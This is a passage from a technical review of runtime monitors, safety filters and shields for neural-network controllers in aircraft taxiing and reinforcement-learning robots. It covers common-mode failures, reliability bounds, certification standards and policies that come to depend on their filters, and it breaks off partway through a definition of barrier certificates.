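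*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a non-probabilistic method that leaves the network out and calculates the weakest condition on the network's outputs that would keep the rest of the system safe. In effect, this replaces a vague requirement for "good perception" with an exact one for a particular aircraft and controller. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* proposes using these conditions during training and testing, and as monitors during operation.

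A monitor that has only the network's outputs can detect a physically impossible sequence. If the estimated position jumps from 1 m left of the line to 1 m right of it in a tenth of a second, the aircraft would have had to move sideways at 20 m/s. A steady error of 1 m passes this check because an aircraft 1 m further over would produce the same sequence. The monitor needs its own estimate of the aircraft's position to detect that error.

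### Recognising an unfamiliar image

Engineers can instead try to detect when the network is likely to be wrong. An out-of-distribution detector, such as Cofer's network-confidence monitor, compares an image with the network's training images. However, the network's errors do not always coincide with unfamiliar images. It may work well with a new kind of grass beside the taxiway but fail on an ordinary-looking image with a faint second line.

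Such a detector is also hard to use as an alarm because unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 percent of these but also 5 percent of ordinary images. In a million images, or about 28 hours at ten a second, it flags 950 unfamiliar images and 49,950 ordinary ones. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are genuine, and it still misses 50 unfamiliar images, which are likely to occur close together. Cofer uses the confidence check for a less demanding task, helping to decide when the aircraft may resume normal operation.

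*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) trains the network to estimate the uncertainty of each feature it finds in the image, so that the uncertainty is large where the errors are large. A separate check, adapted from satellite navigation, tests whether the features are consistent with one another. An aircraft's position and orientation consist of six unknown numbers, and locating the four corners of a runway gives eight measurements, two more than necessary. When one corner is badly wrong, no position and orientation fit all eight closely, and the check rejects the estimate.

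The check is weaker when the network's errors are consistent with each other. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, its four corners may fit together perfectly and give a wrong position with high confidence. The network also learns its uncertainty estimates in training, so they may be wrong on unfamiliar images even if they are well calibrated on familiar ones. Monitors trained from data have the same problem, including the context-aware monitors in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Safe World Models* lists shared data and shared internal representations as sources of common-mode failure, and a monitor trained on the same images as the network has at least the shared data.

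None of these results gives a failure rate for a monitor on a real taxiway. The evidence is strongest for sensors that measure something different from the camera, and that evidence is based mainly on physics.

### How one glare can defeat several monitors

In Cofer's design, the computer-vision monitor uses different software from the network but still needs a camera image. If both use the same camera, glare can interfere with both. It is then better for the vision software to find no line than the wrong line, because the selector can switch to another monitor when no line is found.

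Suppose the aircraft is 1.8 m to the right of the centreline, beyond its limit. Low sun lights up a seam in the tarmac 1.2 m to the right of the real line. The network and the vision monitor both mistake the seam for the centreline, so both estimate that the aircraft is 0.6 m off centre. If the GPS estimate has drifted long enough for the selector to rate it less reliable than the vision estimate, the selector uses vision and resets the GPS estimate to 0.6 m. If GPS then drops out, the inertial monitor also starts from 0.6 m. All the position estimates now have the same 1.2 m error.

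The system has three position monitors, but they are not independent, because one corrects the others. This dependence is harder to see than MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, which was visible in the design from the start. Comparing the camera and GPS estimates before each reset would help. If GPS could have drifted by at most 0.5 m since the last reset, a disagreement of 1.2 m shows that something is wrong, and the aircraft should slow down. Once GPS could have drifted by 1.2 m, the check no longer distinguishes a bad camera estimate from a bad GPS estimate. A better GPS receiver or a second sensor that does not depend on visible light would then help more than another program processing the same image.

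### When failure probabilities can be multiplied

Multiplying the network's measured failure rate by the monitor's can give the wrong estimate of how often both fail together. The following invented figures show how. Each taxi run counts as one demand on the system.

| Conditions | Share of runs | Network fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 1% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
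| All others | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying the overall failure rates gives a joint rate of 1 in 100,000, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and the monitor prevents no failures. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* that the probability of both channels failing is the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how far the same situations are difficult for both. The same formula applies to a system and its monitor, but the covariance is hard to estimate.

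Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a special case in which multiplication is legitimate. Their first channel is complicated and presumed to contain faults, so engineers can claim only that it is reliable. The second is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may contain no faults at all. For that channel they use the probability that it is imperfect instead of its failure rate:

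P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(first channel fails on a demand) × P(second channel is imperfect).

With 10⁻³ for the first channel and 10⁻² for the second, the bound is 10⁻⁵. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and a perfect second channel never fails.
2. If the second channel is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the first one does.
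3. Whether the second channel is perfect was settled when engineers built it and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the first channel's failure probability is known, learning that the second channel is imperfect does not change it, so the two probabilities multiply.

In the glare example, the monitor fails whenever there is glare, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The bound is therefore 10⁻³, which is correct. A measured failure rate of 1 in 100 cannot be used in place of a 1 percent chance of imperfection.

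The result also averages over the engineers' uncertainty about the design. If their figures are right, there is a 99 percent chance that the system never fails and a 1 percent chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. An airline that bought one such design for its whole fleet would get one of these two outcomes on every aircraft, not a steady rate of 1 failure in 100,000 demands.

The bound holds only if each channel can make the system safe on its own, the second channel receives correct inputs, and the switch between the channels works. A monitor that can halt the aircraft usually meets the first condition. If the inputs may be wrong, engineers must count sensor failures separately. The conventional vision monitor is a poor candidate for perfection because fog and worn paint will sometimes make it fail. A simple rule that halts the aircraft when its measured position passes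 a fixed limit is a better candidate, although measuring the position may not be simple.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that a difficulty remains because the engineers' doubts about the two channels may be linked. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that both channels rely on the same mistaken requirement. If the requirement is wrong, the first channel fails on 10 percent of demands and the second is imperfect. If it is right, neither has a fault. The averages are again 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average bound is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1, or 10⁻³.

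### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. If three versions each fail independently in 1 of every 1,000 cases, at least two fail together in only about 3 cases per million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same carefully tested specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran every version on the same million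 random cases and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the total of about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

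About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. Joint failures often involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them.

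Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced one also made mistakes that others shared. The experiment shows that engineers cannot assume programs will fail independently just because the teams that wrote them never met. It does not rule out the reply from supporters of N-version programming that a better development process could restore independence. Nor does it show that extra versions are useless, since a vote can still be more reliable than one program even when joint failures are ten times as frequent as independence would predict.

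Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is very low, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption that software versions fail independently. The issue is current again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. It also matters for automated cars that run two driving systems in parallel.

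The GPS monitor is more plausibly independent of TaxiNet than a second program would be, because it measures a different physical signal. If a different team rewrote TaxiNet, their version would still receive camera images with the same glare.

### The price of needless stops

A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it raises a false alarm once in 1,000 decisions, the aircraft slows or stops needlessly about 36 times an hour, or six times in a ten-minute taxi. Limiting false alarms to one every 100 hours would require a rate below about 3 in 10 million decisions.

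A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more real deviations. Suppose the errors in the monitor's estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 m and are independent from one reading to the next. The table shows the effect of the threshold for an aircraft safely tracking 0.3 m from the centreline and for one at the 1.5 m limit.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per hour at 0.3 m | Chance that one reading misses an aircraft at 1.5 m |
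|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | about 820 | 2% |
| 1.2 m | about 49 | 16% |
| 1.5 m | about 1 | 50% |

No threshold is satisfactory when the sensor's standard deviation is 0.3 m. If a better sensor halves that to 0.15 m, a threshold of 1.2 m produces one false alarm in about 28,000 hours and misses only 2 percent of readings at the limit. A monitor's value therefore depends as much on its accuracy as on its independence.

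Another common remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. This would cut a false-alarm rate of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ if errors were independent, but readings a tenth of a second apart tend to share their errors. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the 36 false alarms an hour come in about 3.6 bursts, and 81 percent of the bursts last for at least three readings. The aircraft would still stop needlessly about three times an hour. Waiting also delays each necessary stop by 0.2 seconds, during which an aircraft drifting at 0.67 m/s moves another 13 cm sideways.

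A needless stop on a taxiway mainly causes delay, but on an active runway it leaves the aircraft in the way of others. Cofer's team therefore made avoiding unnecessary stops a safety requirement, alongside staying on the pavement. The three-level response helps because a false alarm that only slows the aircraft does less harm than one that stops it.

### What the rules ask of the safeguard

Process plants have the most settled rules. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, allows an ordinary control system to remain outside the strict safety requirements, but limits what engineers may claim for it. They may not claim that it reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, or that it causes dangerous situations less often than once in 100,000 hours, which is about 11 years. The safety system must provide the remaining risk reduction. If the control system causes a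 dangerous situation once every 11 years and the safety system fails in 1 of every 1,000 such situations, an accident occurs about once in 11,000 years. This calculation works only if the cause of the dangerous situation does not also disable the safety system, so the standard requires engineers to keep the two systems sufficiently separate and to assess common-cause failures. An add-on can therefore lower the assurance required of the main controller. The standard was not written for learned controllers, but this reasoning does not depend on how the main controller was made.

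ASTM F3269, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft, applies similar reasoning to flight. It describes how to use monitors and a trusted alternative to bound the behaviour of an aircraft that contains a "complex function", such as a neural network. Cofer's taxiing design followed the 2017 version. According to his presentation, the aim was for the FAA to let operators keep changing the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle. The standard is thus meant to let an add-on provide most of the assurance, although a regulator still has to accept the result. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

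European regulators ask for more evidence about the network itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) framework has four parts: trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability, and safety risk mitigation. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* describes the framework, whose aims include controlling the risk that remains because a network is hard to inspect. A monitor fits under risk mitigation. Learning assurance is a separate part, which implies that a monitor supplements evidence about training rather than replacing it.

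In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). An international standard for developing airborne machine learning has taken longer than expected. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

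The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring AI. It keeps the existing rules where they are adequate, including the practice of assigning each component a design assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, with level A the strictest. ARP4754A, the existing guidance on aircraft development, already gives some credit for independent safeguards. If a catastrophe requires two independent components to fail, developers may put one at level A and the other at level B or C.

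An add-on can therefore reduce the assurance required of a learned component under the ordinary FAA approach. But even level C software needs code that developers can trace to requirements, and Cofer objected that a trained network has no such code. Developers would still need a separate way to show that the network is acceptable, unless the FAA accepted the runtime-assurance argument instead.

Research for the agency is exploring both possibilities. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which covers work from 2021 to 2024, assessed runtime assurance and other ways of reducing risk. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) attempts a level A safety argument for a system that uses machine learning to align an aircraft with a runway. The FAA sponsored that report but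 states that it is not agency policy.

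## Reinforcement learning behind a shield: what the policy learns

The taxiing monitors supervised a network that had finished training. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying actions, so engineers may want a safeguard from the start of training to prevent crashes. But the training data will then lack the results of the actions the safeguard blocks. The policy may learn faster, or it may come to depend on corrections that will not always be available.

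### From a safety rule to a set of permitted actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. Engineers build the shield before training begins:

1. They write the safety rule in a formal language, and a program translates it into an automaton. This is a device with a finite number of states that follows events and enters a "violation" state when something breaks the rule. Its states record whatever history the rule depends on.
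2. They write an abstract model of the environment. It leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule and lists every way the surroundings could respond to each action.
3. The program combines the two into a game. The robot picks an action, the environment picks a response, and the environment wins if the automaton reaches the violation state.
4. Working backwards from the violations, the program finds the winning states, from which the robot can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. These states are the safe set of the abstract model.
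5. In each winning state, the shield permits every action after which all possible responses lead to another winning state.

The reward plays no part in these steps, so one shield can serve many tasks in the same environment.

### A robot under a press

Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells numbered 0 to 6, and cells 1 to 5 lie under a press. On each turn the robot moves one cell left or right, or stays still. A warning lamp may light after any turn, and the press comes down two turns later. The robot must not be under it then.

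The automaton has four states: lamp off, two moves left, one move left, and violation. It needs this memory because cell 2 can be safe or fatal, depending on how long ago the lamp came on. The seven cells and the three states other than violation give 21 combinations, and the program works backwards through them:

- With one move left, the robot must be outside after its next move. It can't manage this from cells 2, 3 and 4, so those states are lost.
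- With two moves left, the robot can go from cell 2 to cell 1, or from cell 4 to cell 5, and still get out. Every move from cell 3 ends in a lost state, so cell 3 is lost too.
- With the lamp off, the robot can always end its move in some cell other than 3. No further states are lost, and the search stops with 17 winning states.

The table shows what the shield permits in some of them.

| Robot's cell | Lamp | Permitted actions |
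|---|---|---|
| 2 | Off | Left, stay |
| 2 | Two moves left | Left |
| 1 | Two moves left | Left, stay |
| 1 | One move left | Left |
| 3 | Off | Left, right |

With the lamp off, cell 3 is a winning state, because a robot that starts there can leave at once. But the shield never lets the robot enter cell 3, since the lamp might light just as it arrives. A robot assigned to carry parts from cell 0 to cell 6 will therefore never deliver any, and training cannot change this. The shield is correct under its rule. If engineers rewired the press to give three moves' warning, the same method would produce a shield that lets the robot cross.

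### Offering safe actions or correcting a chosen one

Engineers can connect a shield to a policy in two ways. A pre-shield offers the policy only the permitted actions. A post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces a forbidden one with a permitted one. If the robot is in cell 2 with the lamp off, a pre-shield removes "right" from the options, while a post-shield lets the policy choose "right" but might replace it with "stay".

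According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of available actions at each step, while a post-shield works with any algorithm but can bias learning, because the reward may come from an action the policy did not choose.

A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. The replacement could be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action that the policy rates highest. A fixed action is simple but has to be safe wherever the shield might use it. In the press example, "stay" is a good replacement in cell 2 while the lamp is off but is fatal once the lamp is on.

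### Shields that work with probabilities

The press example assumed that the lamp would light at the worst moment. If engineers know how often it lights, they can build a probabilistic shield, which permits an action when its risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define this risk as the probability that the robot eventually breaks the rule if it takes the action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

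Suppose the lamp lights after 2 percent of turns. Moving from cell 2 into cell 3 then has a risk of 0.02, because the robot is lost if the lamp lights as it arrives and can otherwise leave safely. A threshold of 0.01 forbids the move, while a threshold of 0.05 permits it, so the robot can make its deliveries.

However, the threshold applies to each action separately. A robot that crosses 100 times has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of being under the press at least once. Each crossing passes the test because the definition treats it as the last such risk the robot will take. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, but then the shield again blocks every crossing.

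Pranger and Könighofer tested probabilistic shields in two small grid worlds, averaging five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava to reach a goal, with a 10 percent chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 led to high rewards early in training and few falls. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. It soon learned to reach the goal with a shield threshold of zero, but never learned to avoid capture reliably without a shield.

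Their program, TempestPy, can replace the model's probabilities with an opponent that always responds in the worst way. For both kinds of model, it now uses algorithms whose risk estimates are provably correct. The guarantee applies to the model the user supplies, and writing that model has been one of the main obstacles to using shields. The user has to describe the environment in a specialised modelling language, decide which details the safety rule doesn't need, and write a function that converts the policy's observations into states of the model. A mistake in any of these steps can make a correctly computed shield permit a dangerous action.

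TempestPy generates the models automatically for its own grid worlds, but not for real robots. Its algorithms also list every state individually, so they can handle only small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to address this with a more compact representation and to add automatic translation for robot simulators.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

In the press example, the shielded robot delivers nothing because of the safety rule. If the lamp can light at any moment, no robot that always obeys the rule can cross, with or without a shield. The fair comparison is between the shielded robot and the best policy that never breaks the rule.

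Hsu and colleagues make this comparison with what they call a perfect filter. It knows the largest safe set and overrides an action only if that action could take the system out of this set immediately. Their result follows from two observations:

- The best safe policy never proposes an action that the perfect filter would change, so it performs exactly as well behind the filter as without it.
- Whatever a policy proposes behind the filter, the machine carries out only safe actions. No policy behind the filter can therefore do better than the best safe policy.

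The best performance achievable behind the filter is thus the same as the best safe performance. Engineers can let the filter enforce the safety constraint and optimize the policy for the task alone.

This argument shows that a good policy exists behind the filter, but not that a learning algorithm will find it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) supplies that step by treating the filter as part of the environment, so that every action the policy takes in training has a safe result. The result is an ordinary learning problem, and any algorithm that converges on problems of that type converges here too. If the trained policy scores within ε of the best possible behind the filter, the policy and filter together score within ε of the best safe policy.

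Apart from some technical conditions, the proof depends on these premises:

- The largest safe set is not empty, and engineers have a perfect filter for it.
- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards have a finite limit.
- The same filter remains in place after training.

The result covers only where training ends up if it continues long enough. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

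### Testing the premises

Engineers rarely know the largest safe set. Oh and colleagues used a benchmark with more than 40 observed quantities, far too many for the standard grid computation. They therefore trained networks to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy, so their experiments did not meet the central premise that the largest safe set is known.

Errors in the model are harder to deal with. The proof requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, so every possible outcome of a permitted action must lie in the safe set. If the model describes wind by a bell curve, which has no upper limit, some outcomes will usually lie outside the set, and there may be no safe set at all. Engineers therefore have to assume a maximum disturbance and hope that real disturbances don't exceed it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) faced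 this problem with a small real drone. The largest model error they measured was 0.127, but because the data contained many outliers, they set the filter's limit at 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The filter's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the measured errors above that limit.

To allow for such errors, engineers usually make a filter more conservative than the perfect one. The argument about performance then applies only to the smaller set of policies that the filter permits, and training can find nothing better than the best of these. If a filter kept the robot out of cells 2, 3 and 4 even when the lamp was off, the robot could never pick up a part in cell 2, although a safe policy could.

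The proof of convergence assumes that the filter stays fixed. If engineers train the filter along with the policy, the dynamics of the policy's environment keep changing during training, and the proof no longer applies directly.

Oh and colleagues tested how much of the result holds in practice. Their simulated two-wheeled robot had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle inside walls in the other. They compared two filters, both built on the same learned fallback policy. The value-based filter used a network to estimate whether an action was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the robot could still come to a stop.

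With the rollout-based filter, the robot never hit anything in five training runs on either task. The value-based filter allowed some collisions, though fewer than in training without a filter. In both tasks, the filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and the rollout-based filter led to clearly higher rewards on the circle task. The theorem doesn't predict this gain, which probably arose because the filter kept the robot away from the walls, so more of its experience was useful.

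This supports the claim that filtering need not reduce performance, but the conditions were favourable. The robot can always stop, which gives the filter an easy fallback. A filter inside a simulation can also predict the robot's motion with the same physics that the simulation uses to move it.

### Adding the filter late

The premise that the policy trains with its filter has the clearest experimental support, because several teams have compared training with a filter to adding one after training.

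*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets four-legged robots against each other in simulated games. In the asymmetric game, an attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with this filter in place and keeps the filter on during matches.

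They also trained policies by four other methods that discourage unsafe behaviour without a filter: ending the episode after a violation, subtracting a penalty from the reward, and two ways of keeping the expected number of violations within a budget. They then added the S2C filter to these trained policies. The table shows results for the asymmetric game, and each figure is based on 31,200 matches.

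| Training method | Win rate without filter | Win rate with filter added | Safe matches without filter | Safe matches with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends after a violation | 68% | 46% | 70% | 69% |
| Penalty for violations | 51% | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Budget with an adjustable penalty | 63% | 50% | 68% | 76% |
| Budget enforced at each update | 22% | 31% | 47% | 71% |
| S2C, trained with the filter | – | 78% | – | 88% |

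Adding the filter late made three of the four methods safer overall or left them about as safe, but lowered their win rates by 10 to 22 points. The fourth, which performed very poorly without the filter, improved on both measures. In a symmetric game, where each robot tries to reach the other's line, the late filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 points and always improved safety. S2C won most often in both games.

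Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to the other policies never having trained with the filter. In some states those policies kept outputting unsafe actions, the filter kept intervening, and the robot made little progress. The S2C policies had learned tactics that rarely triggered the filter. Because every policy in the filtered comparison used the same filter, the difference must come from training.

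The team also proved that, with perfect filters, this kind of training can produce a policy that no opponent can exploit, provided the opponent also plays safely. The filter they used was far from perfect, and S2C still broke a safety rule in 10 percent of simulated matches in the symmetric game and 12 percent in the asymmetric one. In ten trials as attacker against a human on a real field, the robot scored in seven and stayed safe in eight.

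*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different filter, a network that takes the proposed action and returns a corrected one in a single step. A second network, used to train the filter, estimates the worst harm that will follow from an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. When no safe action exists, the filter aims for the action with the least predicted harm. Most other filters have no defined output in that situation.

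The policy trains only on the task reward, with the filter in place. Training the policy without the filter's effects reduced the average reward on the task of driving around a circle from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs from 100 to 98.4 percent. On a simpler task, in which a moving point must stay between two limits, safety fell from 100 to 97.5 percent and the reward fell by about 4 percent. A new policy trained behind a finished filter earned a reward of 18.5 on the circle task, almost as high as in the original training. Engineers might therefore be able to reuse one filter for several policies, as the perfect-filter argument suggests.

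FAITH also worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. When the robot walked near a forbidden area, it stayed out in 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80 percent under the unfiltered policy, and earned 97 percent of that policy's reward. After a hard push at the start of a run, the filter made the robot fall away from the area instead of stepping into it to keep its balance. The robot stayed out in 85.5 percent of these runs, barely more than the 84.5 percent for the best of several simpler filters based on control barrier functions, and FAITH's task reward was about a third lower.

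Training with the filter improved the small drone's test score only modestly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the drone fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, so the task and the filter were always in conflict. With the filter on during the test, the best policy trained with it scored 214 out of a possible 250. The best policy trained without it, using a well-chosen penalty for violations, scored 210. Both scores varied by about 14 points between runs. The larger gain came during training, where the share of steps that broke a limit fell from at least 67 percent to about 0.2 percent, a reduction that would matter a great deal when training on a real drone.

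These teams were all testing their own methods, so their results call for some caution. When Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) reran earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* and removed unfair advantages, such as easier starting positions for the new method, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. This concern applies less to the comparisons by Wu and Zhang and their colleagues, because each changes one part of a method and keeps the rest the same.

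### What happens without the filter

A policy trained with a filter may not work without it. In the press example, in cell 2 with the lamp off, a post-shield carries out "stay" whether the policy proposes "stay" or "right". Both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one. A policy that always proposes "right" there can be optimal behind the shield, but it will move under the press if someone switches the shield off.

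A small penalty for each correction breaks the tie by giving "right" slightly less reward than "stay", so the policy learns to propose the safe action itself. The two studies that measured dependence most directly both tested this penalty.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, with ten random starts for each of 88 set-ups. The policies had to balance a pendulum or dock a small spacecraft. For docking, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached the target, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. After training, they tested every policy both with and without the filter.

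Policies sometimes became dependent on the filter, and chance played a large part. With one type of filter, which simulates a backup manoeuvre before each action, policies trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 92 percent of two-dimensional tests with the filter on and 34 percent with it off. For policies trained with the penalty, the figures were 73 and 46 percent. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty did about equally well with the filter on and off, at 89 and 92 percent. On the pendulum, policies did not become dependent, whether or not they were trained with the penalty.

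A policy can have a high success rate without the filter and still depend on it. The next table shows results for two-dimensional docking, using a filter with a safe set computed in advance and PPO, a common learning algorithm that updates a policy from its own recent actions.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Limit violations per run, filter off | Average steps per run, filter off |
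|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |
| Filter, learning from the corrected action | 0% | 0% | 18 | 18 |

Policies trained with the filter and no penalty for interventions docked almost as often when the filter was removed, but they broke the speed limit for most of the journey. They had learned to move fast and rely on the filter to brake. Policies trained with the penalty took three times as long and hardly ever broke the limit.

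The last row shows a training method in which the team recorded the filter's corrected action as if the policy had chosen it, hoping the policy would copy it. PPO is designed to learn from actions its own policy chose, and with this method it failed to learn docking at all. On the pendulum, the method made policies strongly dependent on the filter. They lasted the full 200 steps with the filter on, but only about 65 on average with it off. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise engineers to record the policy's original action when they use algorithms like PPO.

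Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward usually matters more than a filter during training. Across all their experiments, the most consistent method was to penalize violations without using a filter. They recommend training with both a filter and a penalty when the machine must stay safe while it learns.

The drone study tested penalties of different sizes, each proportional to the square of the filter's correction. The scores below are again out of 250.

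| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| With filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| With filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy that scored best with the filter was almost useless without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the score with the filter by about three points and, on average, removed nearly all of the policy's dependence on the filter, although results without the filter still varied widely. At a weight of 100, the policy became too cautious to follow the path closely. The penalty therefore brings back some of the conflict between safety and performance that the perfect filter was supposed to remove.

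With the filter off, however, policies from every training method broke the safety limits, even those that scored well, though less often when the penalty was larger. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise leaving the filter on, even after training with penalties.

### Training with a filter in order to do without one

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) aims to teach the policy the safety constraint, so that the robot needs no filter after training. During training, a control barrier function filters the policy's actions, and an added reward term favours actions the filter would accept. The paper reports that a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

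This is compatible with the evidence that policies can come to depend on a filter, because CBF-RL also rewards the policy for proposing safe actions. The spacecraft and drone policies likewise performed best without a filter when their training included a penalty. Running without a filter also saves computation, and the robot no longer needs an accurate estimate of everything the filter measures.

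But removing the filter also removes its safety proof, which covers any policy behind a valid filter as long as the model holds. The evidence for safety is then the policy's record in trials. If a policy completed 4,096 simulated runs without a failure, engineers could say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,400 runs, but only in conditions like those simulated. To recover a guarantee, they would have to verify the network in closed loop, which is not yet feasible for a humanoid with 29 joints.

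Keeping a filter does not automatically guarantee safety either. The filters in FAITH and S2C are trained networks, and Zhang and colleagues state that theirs offers no formal safety guarantee. For a robot with such a filter, as for one trained by CBF-RL, the evidence of safety is observed results. The filter still has one practical advantage, because engineers can test it separately and keep it when they retrain the policy.

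A policy's dependence on its safety filter matters most when the filter can stop working during operation. On the 737 MAX, MCAS switches off when the aircraft's sensors disagree, and the aircraft can fly without it. If a filter did the same above a policy that had learned to rely on it for braking, that policy would be left in control just when the sensors had become unreliable. Engineers who can't rule this out need either a backup that doesn't rely on the policy, or a policy that they have penalised in training for needing corrections and tested with the filter off.

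## A new obstacle after deployment: override, repair or retrain

The shields and filters in the reinforcement-learning experiments guarded against hazards that engineers had described before training. New hazards can appear after deployment. For example, a rock fall may block part of a tunnel that a mine vehicle uses every day. If engineers proved the vehicle's controller safe for the clear tunnel, that proof doesn't cover the blocked one. They can add a shield that steers the vehicle away from the rocks on every trip, retrain the controller from scratch, or repair only its behaviour near the rocks.

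In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare their own repair method with overriding and retraining the controller.

### What a barrier certificate proves

Each controller in the experiment was a neural network with a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a number and proves that this particular controller is safe. The certificate was also a neural network. It has to meet three conditions:

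- B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) in every state that is not unsafe. Here x′ is the state one step later under the controller, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

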